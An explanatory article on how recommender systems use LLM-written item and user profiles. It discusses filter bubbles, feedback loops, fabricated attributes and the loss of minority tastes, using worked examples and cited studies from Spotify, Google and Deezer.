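# LLM-written user and item profiles in recommender systems, and whether personalised explanations narrow what people see

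## How recommenders work, and what a filter bubble is

A recommender system searches a catalogue too large for anyone to browse and picks the items a particular person is likely to want. Streaming services use recommenders to suggest films and music, shops to suggest products, and social networks to order their feeds. Some developers now add a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to describe items, summarise each user's taste, help order the results and tell the user why an item appeared. Critics worried long before LLMs were added that personalisation limits people to what they already like. That worry takes a new form when a system puts a person's taste into words and uses those words both to choose items and to persuade.

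### One viewer and her list

Ines, an invented viewer, has rated forty films on a streaming service. She gave most of her high ratings to heist films, including *Heat* and *Inside Man*. She also loved a few Japanese dramas, such as *Rashomon*, and gave low ratings to two musicals. The recommender's task is to choose what to show her tonight.

Collaborative filtering recommends items based on other people's behaviour. The software finds viewers whose ratings resemble Ines's, sees that many of them liked the French heist film *Rififi*, and recommends it to her without any information about what happens in the film. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009), a study of how recommenders affect sales, gives Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" as perhaps the best-known example. Content-based recommendation uses the features of the items themselves. If Ines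 liked crime films with a certain director or theme, the software recommends more of them. Many working systems combine the two methods.

Either way, the software usually compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a film, a viewer or a text, arranged so that similar things get similar lists. Suppose each list held only two numbers, one for crime plots and one for slow pace. Ines is (0.9, 0.3), *Rififi* is (0.8, 0.4) and a musical is (0.1, 0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives *Rififi* a score of 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84 for Ines, and the musical 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of numbers, and people usually can't say what any one of them represents. A behavioural embedding comes from what people clicked, played, rated or bought. A text embedding comes from words, which an LLM can help write.

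It helps most when there is little behaviour to learn from. A film added to the catalogue this morning has no viewers, so collaborative filtering has no data for recommending it to Ines, however much she would enjoy it. The same problem, which engineers call cold start, arises with a viewer who has just signed up.

Large services also split the work into two stages. A fast method cuts the whole catalogue down to a short list of candidates, and a slower, more thorough method puts those candidates in order. The second stage is called re-ranking when it reorders a list that an earlier stage has already scored. If the first stage leaves every Japanese drama off the short list, the second cannot add one back.

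### Where a language model comes in

In *End-to-End Personalization* (2025), Ebrat, Ahmadian and colleagues built a film recommender that uses an LLM at all four points where a recommender can include one. They tested it on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings.

The LLM first writes an item profile for each film, a text with fixed fields, based on the film's title, genres and plot overview. It adds descriptors that genre labels don't cover, such as "heist scenarios" or "anti-hero". A new film can have a profile before anyone has watched it.

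The LLM then writes a profile of the viewer. It goes through up to ten films that she rated highly and ten that she rated poorly, five at a time, revising the profile as it goes. Ines's might read "enjoys carefully planned heists with morally doubtful leads; dislikes musicals." *ProMax* (2026), a later system of the same family, treats this generality as what distinguishes written profiles, since they describe a taste without pointing to any specific item. But a general profile can leave things out, as Ines's imaginary one leaves out the Japanese dramas.

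Ebrat and colleagues turn both kinds of profile into embeddings, then refine these with the rating data to select candidate films. They use the LLM a third time to re-rank the top twenty, and its ordering counts for 80 per cent of the final score. The same prompt also produces a short explanation for each film, which cites shared themes, style or cast. This explanation is the only one of the four texts that the viewer needs to see.

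### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Personalised media began as a hopeful idea. In *Less Is More*, a chapter of *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte (1995), a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every newspaper and newswire and write a personal summary, a paper "printed in an edition of one". He called it the Daily Me, but he did not think anyone would want it all the time. On a Sunday afternoon the same reader might prefer the "Daily Us", full of things she never knew would interest her, so he pictured a knob, like a volume control, that turns personalisation up or down.

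In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the activist Eli Pariser described the filters of the big websites as prediction engines that together create "a unique universe of information for each of us". He called this universe the filter bubble. He argued that each person is alone in their bubble, whereas even a golf channel has an audience that shares it. He also argued that people cannot see the bubble, because Google does not tell them who it thinks they are or why they get the results they get, and that they never chose to enter it.

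Pariser's main concern was news and search, but he also discussed films. In his talk *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, he described people who want to have seen *Rashomon* but tonight would rather watch *Ace Ventura* for the fourth time. A filter that learns from first clicks learns only what they want tonight. In a 2011 interview with The Marginalian, *The Filter Bubble*, he also called Netflix's mathematics conservative because it favours a film you will rate four over one with even odds of a five or a one. This example supports his argument less than he wanted, because the riskier film averages three stars, so any system that ranks by expected rating will favour the safe four. Ines might agree with that choice.

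People often use "echo chamber" to mean the same thing as "filter bubble". The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, distinguishes them by cause. An echo chamber is an enclosed media space that amplifies the messages inside it and shields them from rebuttal, and people may have chosen to enter it. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the person inside. The review found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis in news, where algorithmic selection was generally associated with slightly more varied reading. It also notes that data from a single platform cannot establish that anyone lives in an enclosed space, since people use other sources as well. The same limit applies to films. A streaming service's logs can show that Ines watches a smaller range of films there than she used to,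 but not what she sees at the cinema or whether she has cut herself off from anything.

### The feedback loop

The mechanism that could produce a bubble is easier to pin down than the bubble. For Ines it runs like this:

1. The service trains its recommender on what she and everyone else have watched.
2. It shows her a row of twenty films. Given her history, fourteen are heist films.
3. She watches six films that month. Five come from the row, and four of those are heists.
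4. The service logs all six as evidence of her taste. Nothing in the log separates a film that she would have sought out anyway from one that she took because it was in front of her.
5. The service retrains on the longer log, and next month's row holds sixteen heist films.

The fourth step causes the harm. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) use "algorithmic confounding" to mean that the recommender's own influence on behaviour gets mixed up with the preferences it is meant to estimate. They simulated communities of 100 users and compared a recommender trained once with one retrained at every round. As the loop repeated, users' behaviour grew more alike, but they got no more benefit from what they chose. The simulated users' tastes were fixed throughout, so people's choices can become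 more alike without any change in what they like.

A model by Fleder and Hosanagar shows the loop at its barest. There are two products, white and black. Left alone, each customer buys white with probability *p*. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer follows the recommendation with probability *r*. The chance that the next sale is white is then

- *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* if white is ahead,
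- *p*(1 − *r*) if white is behind.

If customers like the two products equally (*p* = 0.5) and follow the recommendation four times in ten (*r* = 0.4), whichever product is ahead sells with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. Eventually one product gains a lead by chance and never loses it, so it ends up with about 70 per cent of sales although nobody preferred it. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated the loop with several recommendation algorithms and also found that it amplified the bias towards popular items, generally more strongly for users in the minority group.

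Fleder and Hosanagar left content-based systems out of their study because such systems do not use historical sales data and so do not naturally raise the question of a self-reinforcing cycle. This reasoning applies only partly to LLM-written profiles. An item profile written from a plot overview ignores sales, but a user profile is written from the user's history, which the recommender has partly shaped. Other people's purchases may therefore drop out of the cycle, but the user's own choices remain in it.

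### Narrowing, homogenisation and popularity concentration

"Less diverse" can describe three different changes. Narrowing means that one user is shown or consumes a smaller range of items or categories over time. Homogenisation means that what different users see or consume overlaps more over time. Popularity concentration means that a few items get a growing share of all exposure. One of these can increase while another decreases, even with only two users.

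In January, Ines watches a heist film, a Japanese drama, a comedy and a documentary. Her neighbour Tom watches the same comedy and documentary, plus a western and a horror film. By June, Ines watches four heist films and Tom watches four westerns.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Genres each viewer watches | 4 | 1 |
| Films that both have watched, out of all films watched | 2 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
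| Largest share of all viewings held by one film | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Both viewers' range has narrowed severely, while homogenisation has fallen to zero and popularity concentration has also fallen. This matches Pariser's description of a filter bubble, in which each person is alone. If the service had instead led both viewers to watch the same eight hits from eight genres in June, each viewer's range would have broadened, but their viewing would have become identical. Fleder and Hosanagar found a milder version of this in their simulations, where recommenders could steer each person to new products while steering people towards the same ones. This may explain why so many users sincerely say that recommendations have broadened their tastes.

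People who confuse these changes end up arguing about different things. In *Simple Explanations in a Complex World*, Bruns, a critic of the filter bubble idea, cites several studies in which different people got much the same search results. This is good evidence against the claim that each of us sees a separate universe of information. But Bruns also notes that some of the researchers came to see this sameness, which is a form of homogenisation, as the more serious problem.

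The pattern in the table also appears in simulations based on real data. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) took the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm and simulated two further years, retraining the recommender each month. Each user's listening grew steadily more concentrated on fewer of the artists in their history, while the overlap between users fell very slightly. On Amazon purchase data, each user's purchases also became more concentrated, but the overlap between users rose markedly. In both cases, the narrowing appeared at every simulated level of reliance on recommendations, including zero, so the recommender cannot be its only cause. The simulated users' own tendency to return to past favourites must account for some of it.

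Popularity concentration can also increase without homogenisation. In the Last.fm simulations, the top tracks gained plays but almost no new listeners, because existing fans played them more often.

### Two routes to a narrower range

LLM personalisation could narrow what Ines watches by narrowing what the service shows her. If her profile mentions heist films but omits the Japanese dramas, both the candidates and their order will favour heist films, and she cannot pick a title that is missing from the row. *ProEx* (2025), which proposes writing several profiles per user instead of one, warns that recommendation models can inherit and magnify any flaw in an LLM-written profile.

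Her viewing could also narrow if the row stayed the same. Suppose the twenty films include *Rififi* and *Tokyo Story*, a quiet family drama. "Because you loved the planning in *Heat*" works as an explanation for *Rififi* but not for *Tokyo Story*. If reasons drawn from the bulk of her history make the familiar kind of film more tempting, her viewing narrows while her exposure stays the same. The opposite could also happen, since a good explanation might persuade her to try *Tokyo Story*. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, by Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, reports an online experiment with 759 participants that compared generic with contextualised explanations of film recommendations. The experiment measured participants' perceptions and intentions, not what they went on to watch.

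The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues contains no explanations, but they would be easy to add. At each choice, a user picks from the recommended list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. A flawed profile changes the list, while a persuasive explanation changes the adoption rate or which film the user picks from the list. Ines's choices are logged, so an explanation that sways her this month also changes what the service shows her next month.

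## Expanding item descriptions with an LLM

A service needs a description of each film before it can use text to match films to Ines. Some systems also write user profiles from these descriptions, so a mistake in the description of *Rififi* can spread to the profile of anyone who has watched it.

Later work often cites two early systems, presented at conferences in 2024. KAR, by Xi and colleagues, used an LLM to generate extra features for an existing recommender. RLMRec, by Ren and colleagues, used an LLM to write profiles of both items and users and fed these into collaborative filtering. Ebrat and colleagues fault KAR for relying on features that stay fixed once written. That matters less for films than for people, since a film's plot doesn't change.

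### From a plot line to a profile

The procedure differs little from system to system:

1. **Gather the facts.** Ebrat and colleagues took each film's title, genres and plot overview from The Movie Database, an online film catalogue. Other systems add reviews.
2. **Fix the fields.** Every item gets the same headings in the same order, so that software can compare like with like.
3. **Prompt the LLM.** The prompt contains the facts, the fields and some limits. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Recommendation Explanation Generation with Hierarchical Aggregation*, ask for at most fifty words in a machine-readable format, and tell the LLM to write "None" if it cannot summarise the item.
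4. **Check the output** against the facts that went in.
5. **Store the text and its embedding.** Ebrat and colleagues turn each profile into a list of 384 numbers. *RALLRec+* (2025) also embeds the bare title and joins the two lists end to end, so the original title still counts alongside whatever the LLM wrote.

Ebrat and colleagues use four fields, and their user profiles have the same four. Suppose the database entry for *Rififi* reads "Crime, thriller. Tony, just out of prison, joins three friends to rob a Paris jeweller." An LLM might expand it like this (the profile is invented):

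| Field | What it holds | *Rififi* |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | The core story or theme | A thief fresh from prison plans a jewel robbery with three friends. |
| Attributes | Genres and short tags | Crime, thriller, heist, Paris, anti-hero |
| Description | More on plot and characters | The break-in lasts about half an hour, without dialogue or music. A dogged detective closes in on the crew. |
| Dislikes | Attributes that do not fit | Comedy, supernatural events |

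The overview only rewords the entry. The silent break-in is real and famous, but the entry doesn't mention it, so the LLM must have picked it up in training. The detective is an error, because the person who goes after the crew is a rival gangster. Nothing in the text distinguishes the true addition from the false one, and the false one makes *Rififi* seem more similar to *Heat*, which Ines loved and which does have a dogged detective.

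A "dislikes" field makes sense for Ines, who dislikes musicals, but it is odd for a film. It adds the word "comedy" to the profile of *Rififi*, which isn't one. Embedding models don't always handle negation well, so this could pull the film towards comedies. Ebrat and colleagues did not test each field separately.

They compared the four-field layout with text merged into a single block, and report that the fields consistently did better. Their figures for viewers with fewer than ten ratings are mixed. The fields scored slightly higher on precision, the share of recommended films that the viewer liked (0.566 against 0.555), but the single block scored clearly higher on recall, the share of the viewer's liked films that the system found (0.241 against 0.183). Each layout also did better on one of two further measures of ranking quality. Fixed fields are worth using because they make profiles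 easier to check, but the evidence that they improve recommendations for new viewers is weak.

### Adding reviews

Sun and colleagues point out that many catalogue items share similar titles and categories, so profiles written from these alone come out much the same. Reviews add details missing from the catalogue, such as a film's unbearably tense robbery scene or a last half hour that drags.

Popular items have more reviews than fit comfortably in a prompt. Earlier systems picked a few at random. Sun and colleagues have the LLM summarise reviews in groups of four, then summarise groups of those summaries, repeating until one remains. They tested the profiles only indirectly, by scoring how closely the system's final explanations matched reference explanations. With the rest of the system held constant, layered summaries raised the score from 0.4319 to 0.4347 on Amazon books and from 0.4192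 to 0.4250 on Yelp businesses. A model with a very long context window scored 0.4100 when given all the reviews at once and 0.4142 when it summarised them in layers. These gains are small for a step that took up to twenty hours, and a builder on a budget could reasonably stay with a random sample.

Whether to use reviews at all makes more difference. In *Offline Reasoning for Efficient Recommendation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LLM-written item texts to reorder short lists of Amazon books, and counted how often a book the user went on to review appeared in the top ten. Without item texts, this happened 10.0 per cent of the time. Summaries written from metadata raised this to 10.4 per cent, and texts that also used reviews raised it to 10.8. With a second method of picking candidates, the corresponding figures were 10.7, 11.1 and 11.5. Reviews therefore seem to add about as much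 again as metadata does, though the comparison is imperfect because the texts that used reviews also took a different form. Each book had several, and they described readers more than the book.

Reviews have drawbacks that these scores don't capture. They come only from people who found the film, often through the recommender, so using them lets past exposure influence a description that could have been independent of it. Reviews are also unavailable for a film that has just been released.

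### Adding related people, places and genres

A knowledge graph stores facts as named links between things. *Rififi* links to Jules Dassin by "directed by", and Dassin links to *Topkapi*, another heist film. Ahn, Shin and Seo (2026), in *Enriching Semantic Profiles into Knowledge Graph for Recommender Systems*, use such links in four steps:

1. They turn each link into a plain sentence ("*Rififi* was directed by Jules Dassin") and add a sentence naming other items that share the link.
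2. They give these sentences to an LLM with a random sample of reviews, and ask it to describe the item and say who would like it and why.
3. They have the LLM profile everything else in the graph, such as directors and genres, from the profiles of the items linked to it. Dassin's profile would draw on those of *Rififi* and *Topkapi*. User profiles come last.
4. They embed all the profiles and let the information spread along the links, so that a description of Dassin can influence the score of a film he directed.

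They then removed one kind of profile at a time from the fourth step. The figures give recall in the top twenty:

| | Amazon books | Amazon films and TV | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All profiles | 0.2186 | 0.2167 | 0.1030 |
| Without item profiles | 0.2164 | 0.2164 | 0.1022 |
| Without profiles of related things | 0.2094 | 0.2131 | 0.0995 |

Removing the item profiles barely changes accuracy. Ahn and colleagues explain that the metadata already holds most of what those profiles contain, and that the system still needs them to write the other profiles. Describing directors and genres improves accuracy more than describing the items themselves, but it requires many extra descriptions. The book dataset, for example, has 8,696 books and 23,687 related entities.

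A second test on the books compared ways of writing the profiles. Recall was 0.2127 with no profiles, 0.2156 with sentences filled in from a template, 0.2176 when a small open model (Qwen3-4B) refined those sentences, and 0.2186 when GPT-4o did. At this list length, the template alone produced about half of the gain achieved with GPT-4o. Its share was much smaller in the top ten and somewhat larger in the top forty.

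How the system uses the text matters far more than who writes it. Ahn and colleagues add each profile's embedding to the graph's own embedding before information spreads through the graph, then subtract it afterwards. Without the subtraction, recall fell to 0.1369, far below the result with no profiles. A builder who adds good descriptions and sees worse recommendations should check how the system combines them before rewriting the prompt.

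### Describing who would like it

Kim and colleagues go further and index each item under several imagined readers, in a method called persona-based item indexing. The LLM first summarises the item's metadata. It then notes from each review what kind of item the reviewer prefers, why they bought this one, what they judge it by and when they use it. It uses the summary and these notes to write two to seven personas, each with a name, a description and a reason for liking the item. One persona for *The Shadow in the Glass*, a dark retelling of Cinderella, is "The Dark Storyline Seeker", who enjoys suspense and flawed characters and does not read for comfort.

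An item's score for a user is the similarity between that user and the item's best-matching persona. In the two-number embeddings from earlier, the first number represents crime plots and the second slow pace. *Rififi* might have one persona for lovers of careful robberies, (0.9, 0.1), and another for lovers of patient, atmospheric films, (0.2, 0.9). Ines, at (0.9, 0.3), matches the first with 0.84 and the second with 0.45, so the film scores 0.84 for her. A viewer at (0.1, 0.9), who rarely watches crime films, matches the second with 0.83. A single profile halfway between the two personas would score about 0.65 for Ines and 0.51 for the other viewer, and might not appeal strongly to either.

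Kim and colleagues varied the number of personas per book for 13,302 users and found that more personas helped modestly. The right book appeared in the top five 4.9 per cent of the time with one persona and 5.4 per cent with seven. For the top ten, the figure rose only from 8.2 to 8.5 per cent. Human raters also preferred several personas to a single merged one, by more than thirty percentage points on faithfulness to the reviews.

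This method could widen what people see, because it could help a crime film reach someone who doesn't watch crime films. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy, not range, so this remains a conjecture. One reason to doubt it is that the personas come from an item's existing audience. If only heist fans ever found *Rififi*, all seven of its personas may be heist fans.

### Invented attributes

The false detective in *Rififi* is an example of fabrication, the best-known failure. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that LLMs often fabricate item descriptions and lack accurate information about new releases. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) uses two checks for invented user attributes, and the same arithmetic works for films.

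One check compares the output with a trusted list. The error rate is

1 − (generated attributes that are on the list ÷ all generated attributes).

If the LLM gives *Rififi* five attributes and four are on the list, the rate is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The result depends heavily on the list. For example, if the database doesn't mention the silent break-in, it would count as an invention even though it is true.

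The other check runs the same prompt twice and counts how often the answers differ. It needs no list, but it misses any mistake that the LLM makes every time. An LLM that associates heist films with detectives may well add a detective to its description of *Rififi* on every run.

The survey's remedies are to look up reliable facts and put them in the prompt, or to train the LLM further on data from the catalogue's domain. A builder can also forbid the LLM from adding anything that the supplied facts don't support. That would remove both the detective and the silent break-in, and details like the break-in are much of the reason for using an LLM.

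### Stock phrases

An LLM can also write descriptions that are accurate but too generic to be useful. If it describes every heist film as "a tense caper with a morally ambiguous crew", the films' embeddings end up close together and the descriptions no longer help the system choose between them.

*Language Models as Semantic Augmenters for Sequential Recommenders* (2025) embedded the LLM-written texts and counted how many were close to one another. The texts for pet supplies and musical instruments had many near-matches, which suggests that the LLMs reused phrases. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so more than GPT-4o mini. In most other categories, each text was distinct from over 90 per cent of the rest.

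In a catalogue of 5,000 films, that still allows up to 500 near-matches for each one, and these are likely to be films of the same kind, which the system most needs to tell apart. *Unified Semantic and ID Representation Learning for Deep Recommenders* (2025) reports that about 17 per cent of items came out as duplicates because the embeddings of their texts were too similar, although an LLM may not have written those texts. It suggests giving each item a small unique code alongside the text. A builder could also show the LLM several similar films at once and ask what sets each apart.

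If the descriptions of twenty heist films are too similar to tell the films apart, the recommender will often have to rank them by rating data, which favours films that are already popular. Similar descriptions could therefore concentrate recommendations even more on popular films. This is also a conjecture, because the similarity counts don't measure what users were shown.

### Obscure items

LLMs seem likely to write worse descriptions of films that few people have discussed, but this appears not to have been measured directly. The nearest evidence is from *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025), which asked six LLMs to name the directors of nearly 11,000 films without looking anything up. All six did better on more popular films, as measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the film, though the correlations were modest (0.09 to 0.32 after controlling for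 related factors). The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, named the right director for 21 per cent of the films but gave its answers an average probability of 75 per cent. In the five open models, 48 to 64 per cent of wrong answers named someone better known than the true director.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones surely make fewer such errors. The task also differs from writing a profile, because a profile prompt can include the director's name. The result is most relevant to details that an LLM adds from memory. For an obscure film, those details are more likely to be wrong, and the errors are harder to catch.

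Tests on famous films can hide the problem. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o reproduced about 81 per cent of sampled item entries from MovieLens-1M, one of the two datasets that Ebrat and colleagues used. An LLM may write worse descriptions for a service whose catalogue is less well known.

Obscure items can still gain from LLM-written text if it is based on evidence. Kim and colleagues' personas raised the top-ten hit rate by 16 to 19 per cent for the least-reviewed fifth of books, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the most-reviewed fifth. But a measure that also counts position within the ten showed no consistent difference. *RRCM* (2026) tests a system that looks up metadata as needed. On the rarest fifth of target books on Goodreads, methods that retrieve metadata did substantially better than those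 that don't.

*SimUSER* (2025) offers a simple way to find the films that need this help. It asks the LLM for a film's genre and treats the film as unknown if the answer doesn't match the database. The LLM can guess the genre from a title like *Murder on the Orient Express*, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it knows the film. A wrong answer is more useful, because it identifies a film for which the builder should supply the facts and tell the LLM to add nothing.

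## Summarising a user's history into a profile

A builder can check the profile of *Rififi* against a plot summary, but has no similar reference for Ines's taste. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes profiles for millions of Spotify listeners, and points out that no single correct profile exists to compare the results with. A user's taste also changes, and the user may read the profile.

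Writing a user profile takes five steps: choosing part of the history, arranging it, having an LLM fill in the fields, filtering out guesses that the service should not make, and rewriting the profile as new behaviour comes in. Any of these steps can leave out one of the user's tastes, but much of the loss happens in the first two.

### Choosing and arranging the history

Ebrat and colleagues select a user's ten favourite films from those rated four or five stars and the ten least-liked from those rated one or two, leaving out three-star films. The LLM processes the films in batches of five and revises the profile after each batch, which keeps every prompt short. The low-rated films provide material for "dislikes".

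This selection can under-represent a minor interest before the LLM writes anything. Suppose Ines gave five stars to fifteen heist films and three Japanese dramas. If the software picks ten of these eighteen at random, it will include at most one drama about 41 per cent of the time. Even if the first batch includes a drama, later revisions may drop that interest from the profile, because they may draw only on heists and musicals.

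Spotify's system gives the LLM totals instead of a list of favourites. They cover several time spans and include artists, tracks, genres, podcasts, audiobooks, followed artists and shows, and items the listener has hidden. They also show how much of the listening is new or repeated, and when during the week it happens. Spotify prompts the LLM to prioritise recent evidence but keep lasting preferences. Totals are much shorter than a full listening history, so they take less compute to process, and they can show how much of the listening each taste accounts for.

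*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, from Google, for an unnamed video platform with billions of users. The system sorts each viewer's watched videos into clusters and gives the LLM a few titles from each cluster. Titles worked better than video descriptions, which often contain promotional text and music credits.

When Wang and colleagues gave an LLM one viewer's titles in the order they were watched, it summarised them as "bengali tv shows", but when they sorted the titles into clusters first, it named four particular series. An LLM seems more likely to use a general phrase when it has to cover everything on a long mixed list.

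### Filling the fields

Ebrat and colleagues reuse their film fields for users, while Spotify's user profiles have four fields of their own: Music Taste, Podcast Taste, Audiobook Taste and Listening Rhythms, which covers when and how someone listens. Other parts of the service can use only the fields they need. Separate fields may also make the LLM less likely to guess at a taste in audiobooks when someone has barely listened to any.

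Spotify listeners can add a note, such as "more jazz". The system keeps notes separate from behaviour so that the LLM can distinguish what listeners asked for from what they played. Listeners cannot edit the profile directly, and a note takes effect only when the system next rewrites the profile. Requests for more of something work better than requests for less.

All these rules make the prompt long and therefore expensive to run for millions of people. Fazelnia and colleagues tried shortening the instructions with LLMLingua, a tool that deletes the words carrying the least information. An LLM then scored the resulting profiles for factual accuracy. Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

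| Instructions | Tokens | Accuracy (1–10) | Profiles in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | about 6,800 | 8.66 | 100% |
| 2× compression | 3,428 | 8.61 | 100% |
| 4× compression | 1,803 | 7.80 | 73.1% |
| 8× compression | 1,202 | 3.31 | 16.5% |

Halving the length of the instructions barely reduced quality, but at the next level of shortening more than a quarter of the profiles were unusable. Short prompts can still work if a person or program writes them to be short. An automated search for better wording produced a prompt of about 2,000 tokens that scored 80.2 per cent, averaged across several quality measures. Among seven handwritten prompts, the longest gave the most accurate and coherent profiles, while a shorter one gave the most specific profiles, and specificity may matter more than coherence for a listener with unusual tastes.

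### Keeping sensitive guesses out

A listening history can suggest someone's religion, health or state of mind. If a listener plays six podcasts about divorce, it is accurate to write in her profile that she "has recently played podcasts about divorce". Writing that she "is going through a divorce" is a guess, and she may see it on her screen.

Before running the LLM, Spotify's system filters out notes that are irrelevant, unsafe or written to manipulate the model. The prompt forbids sensitive inferences. The system then checks the output for guesses about protected attributes, identifying details, unsupported claims about artists and what Fazelnia and colleagues call "emotional overreach". The team also wrote roughly fifty difficult test cases, including accounts that several people share and notes that contradict the listener's behaviour.

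Google's system runs each new profile through a safety classifier. If the classifier flags the text, the system goes back to the viewer's previous safe profile. This is sensible, but a viewer whose new interest keeps setting off the classifier could keep an old profile for a long time.

### Refreshing the profile

Both companies store profiles instead of writing a new one for each request. When someone opens Google's platform, the system checks whether the stored profile is missing or out of date. If it is, the current visit goes ahead while a background job writes a new profile for the next one, so the profile always lags a little behind the viewer's activity.

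Rewriting a profile could also change it needlessly, since an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. Fazelnia and colleagues rewrote profiles after three and seven days and compared their embeddings with the originals. The similarity was 0.954 after three days and 0.955 after seven, where 1 means identical. About 95 per cent of the input data had stayed the same, so the test shows that the LLM writes similar profiles from similar data. The team did not measure how quickly a profile responds when someone's taste changes, and leaves that to future work.

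Stability has a drawback too. If this week's profile leaves out a listener's jazz, next week's will probably leave it out as well.

### Whether listeners recognise themselves

The most careful test of whether such profiles fit the people they describe comes from the music service Deezer. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, recruited 64 of the company's employees and wrote twelve profiles for each:

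1. They took four windows of the person's listening history: 30, 90, 180 and 365 days.
2. In each window, they found the fifteen artists that the person had played most, and each artist's most-played track.
3. They gave these fifteen tracks to three LLMs (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), with play counts, genres, countries of origin and other details.
4. Each LLM wrote one paragraph per window.

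Participants then rated how well seventeen profiles, presented in random order, matched their taste on a scale from 1 to 7. Twelve were their own and five were decoys that described other people. Some people give high marks to everything, so Sguerra and colleagues subtracted each person's median decoy score from the ratings of their own profiles. If someone rated one of their own profiles 6 and their median decoy score was 3, that profile's adjusted score would be +3.

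People rated their own profiles above the decoys. The length of the window made no significant difference, but the choice of LLM did, and Llama's profiles scored best. They were also the longest and often named artists and tracks, which some participants liked, although the prompt discouraged it. A high rating may therefore partly reflect style. Several participants also complained about invented tracks or artists in the wrong genre.

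Specialists, whose listening stays within a narrow range, rated their profiles higher than generalists did, probably because fifteen tracks can represent a narrow taste but not a wide one. Older participants also gave higher ratings. A preference for popular music made no clear difference.

Profiles based on more rap also scored lower with all three LLMs, and profiles based on more metal scored higher. Metal fans might simply enjoy reading that they like metal, but both patterns remained after Sguerra and colleagues adjusted for each person's long-term genre mix, age and degree of specialisation. The cause could be poor genre labels for rap or something in the LLMs, and it is unclear from the study which. The participants were 64 people from one company, so the results are more useful as a reason to test for such differences than as an estimate of their size.

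The team then used the profiles to recommend music. For each person, they mixed ten tracks the person had played, none of them used to write the profile, with 1,000 the person had not played. A model ranked all the tracks by similarity to the profile, and the team counted how many of the ten ranked in the top ten.

People's ratings of their profiles were only weakly related to recommendation quality. Profiles that people rated higher led to slightly better recommendations with Llama and Gemini, but not with DeepSeek. Longer windows improved recommendations for two of the three LLMs without improving ratings, though the improvement is partly because the test tracks came from the whole year. Listeners with popular tastes got better recommendations but did not recognise themselves more readily in their profiles. A builder who measures only ratings or only recommendation quality could easily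 miss a failure in the other.

Sguerra and colleagues suggest writing one profile for people to read and another for recommending. Each would then suit its purpose better, but a listener who corrects the profile she can see would not be correcting the one used to choose her music.

Google's surveys produced more favourable results, but on an easier question. Wang and colleagues showed thousands of US viewers three videos from one cluster of their history, with the LLM's label for it. Over 80 per cent said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely. This shows that the labels fit their clusters, but the survey did not test whether the clusters covered the viewer's interests as a whole. In a second survey, 57 per cent preferred the LLM's description of their interests to topics from a conventional database, and 20 per cent rated the two equally. The main reasons for dissatisfaction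 included missing interests, outdated ones and interests that the LLM had inferred from occasional viewing.

### How a minority taste disappears

One Deezer participant listened to a lot of reggae but found none of it in the profiles. Another said the profiles left out Carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they loved but seldom streamed, mainly "because I don't know how to find good tracks for these genres." This person most needs a recommender's help with genres that rarely appear in their play counts.

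A worked example shows how this happens. Ines's neighbour Tom plays 1,000 tracks in a year, of which 70 per cent are rock, 20 per cent jazz and 10 per cent classical. He listens to each in a different way:

- **Rock:** twenty songs by four bands, 35 plays each.
- **Jazz:** one favourite tune, 40 plays, and 160 other tracks by eight musicians, one play each.
- **Classical:** a hundred recordings by four performers, one play each.

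The service summarises Tom's taste from his fifteen most-played tracks, which are the jazz tune and fourteen rock songs. Jazz is a fifth of his listening but only a fifteenth of these tracks, and classical music is missing because he likes to explore it instead of replaying the same pieces.

Deezer's rule, which takes one track from each of the top fifteen artists, gives a very different result (assuming his eight other jazz musicians have twenty plays each and his classical performers twenty-five):

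| | Share of plays | Fifteen most-played tracks | One track from each of the top fifteen artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 70% | 14 | 4 |
| Jazz | 20% | 1 | 7 |
| Classical | 10% | 0 | 4 |

Now the sample understates rock. Deezer's prompt includes play counts, so the LLM could still work out that rock comes first if it used them. Drawing fifteen plays at random would be fairer on average. Even then, the chance of drawing no classical music is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent. Tom's service would need 29 random plays to bring that below 5 per cent.

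The LLM can omit more of the user's history when it writes the summary. Sguerra and colleagues print one participant's fifteen tracks, which are mostly Latin and electronic but include three for sleep or relaxation, among them "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)". The profiles by Gemini and Llama mentioned calming music, but DeepSeek's, written from the same list, did not. The participant rated Gemini's profile 7 and the other two 4 each.

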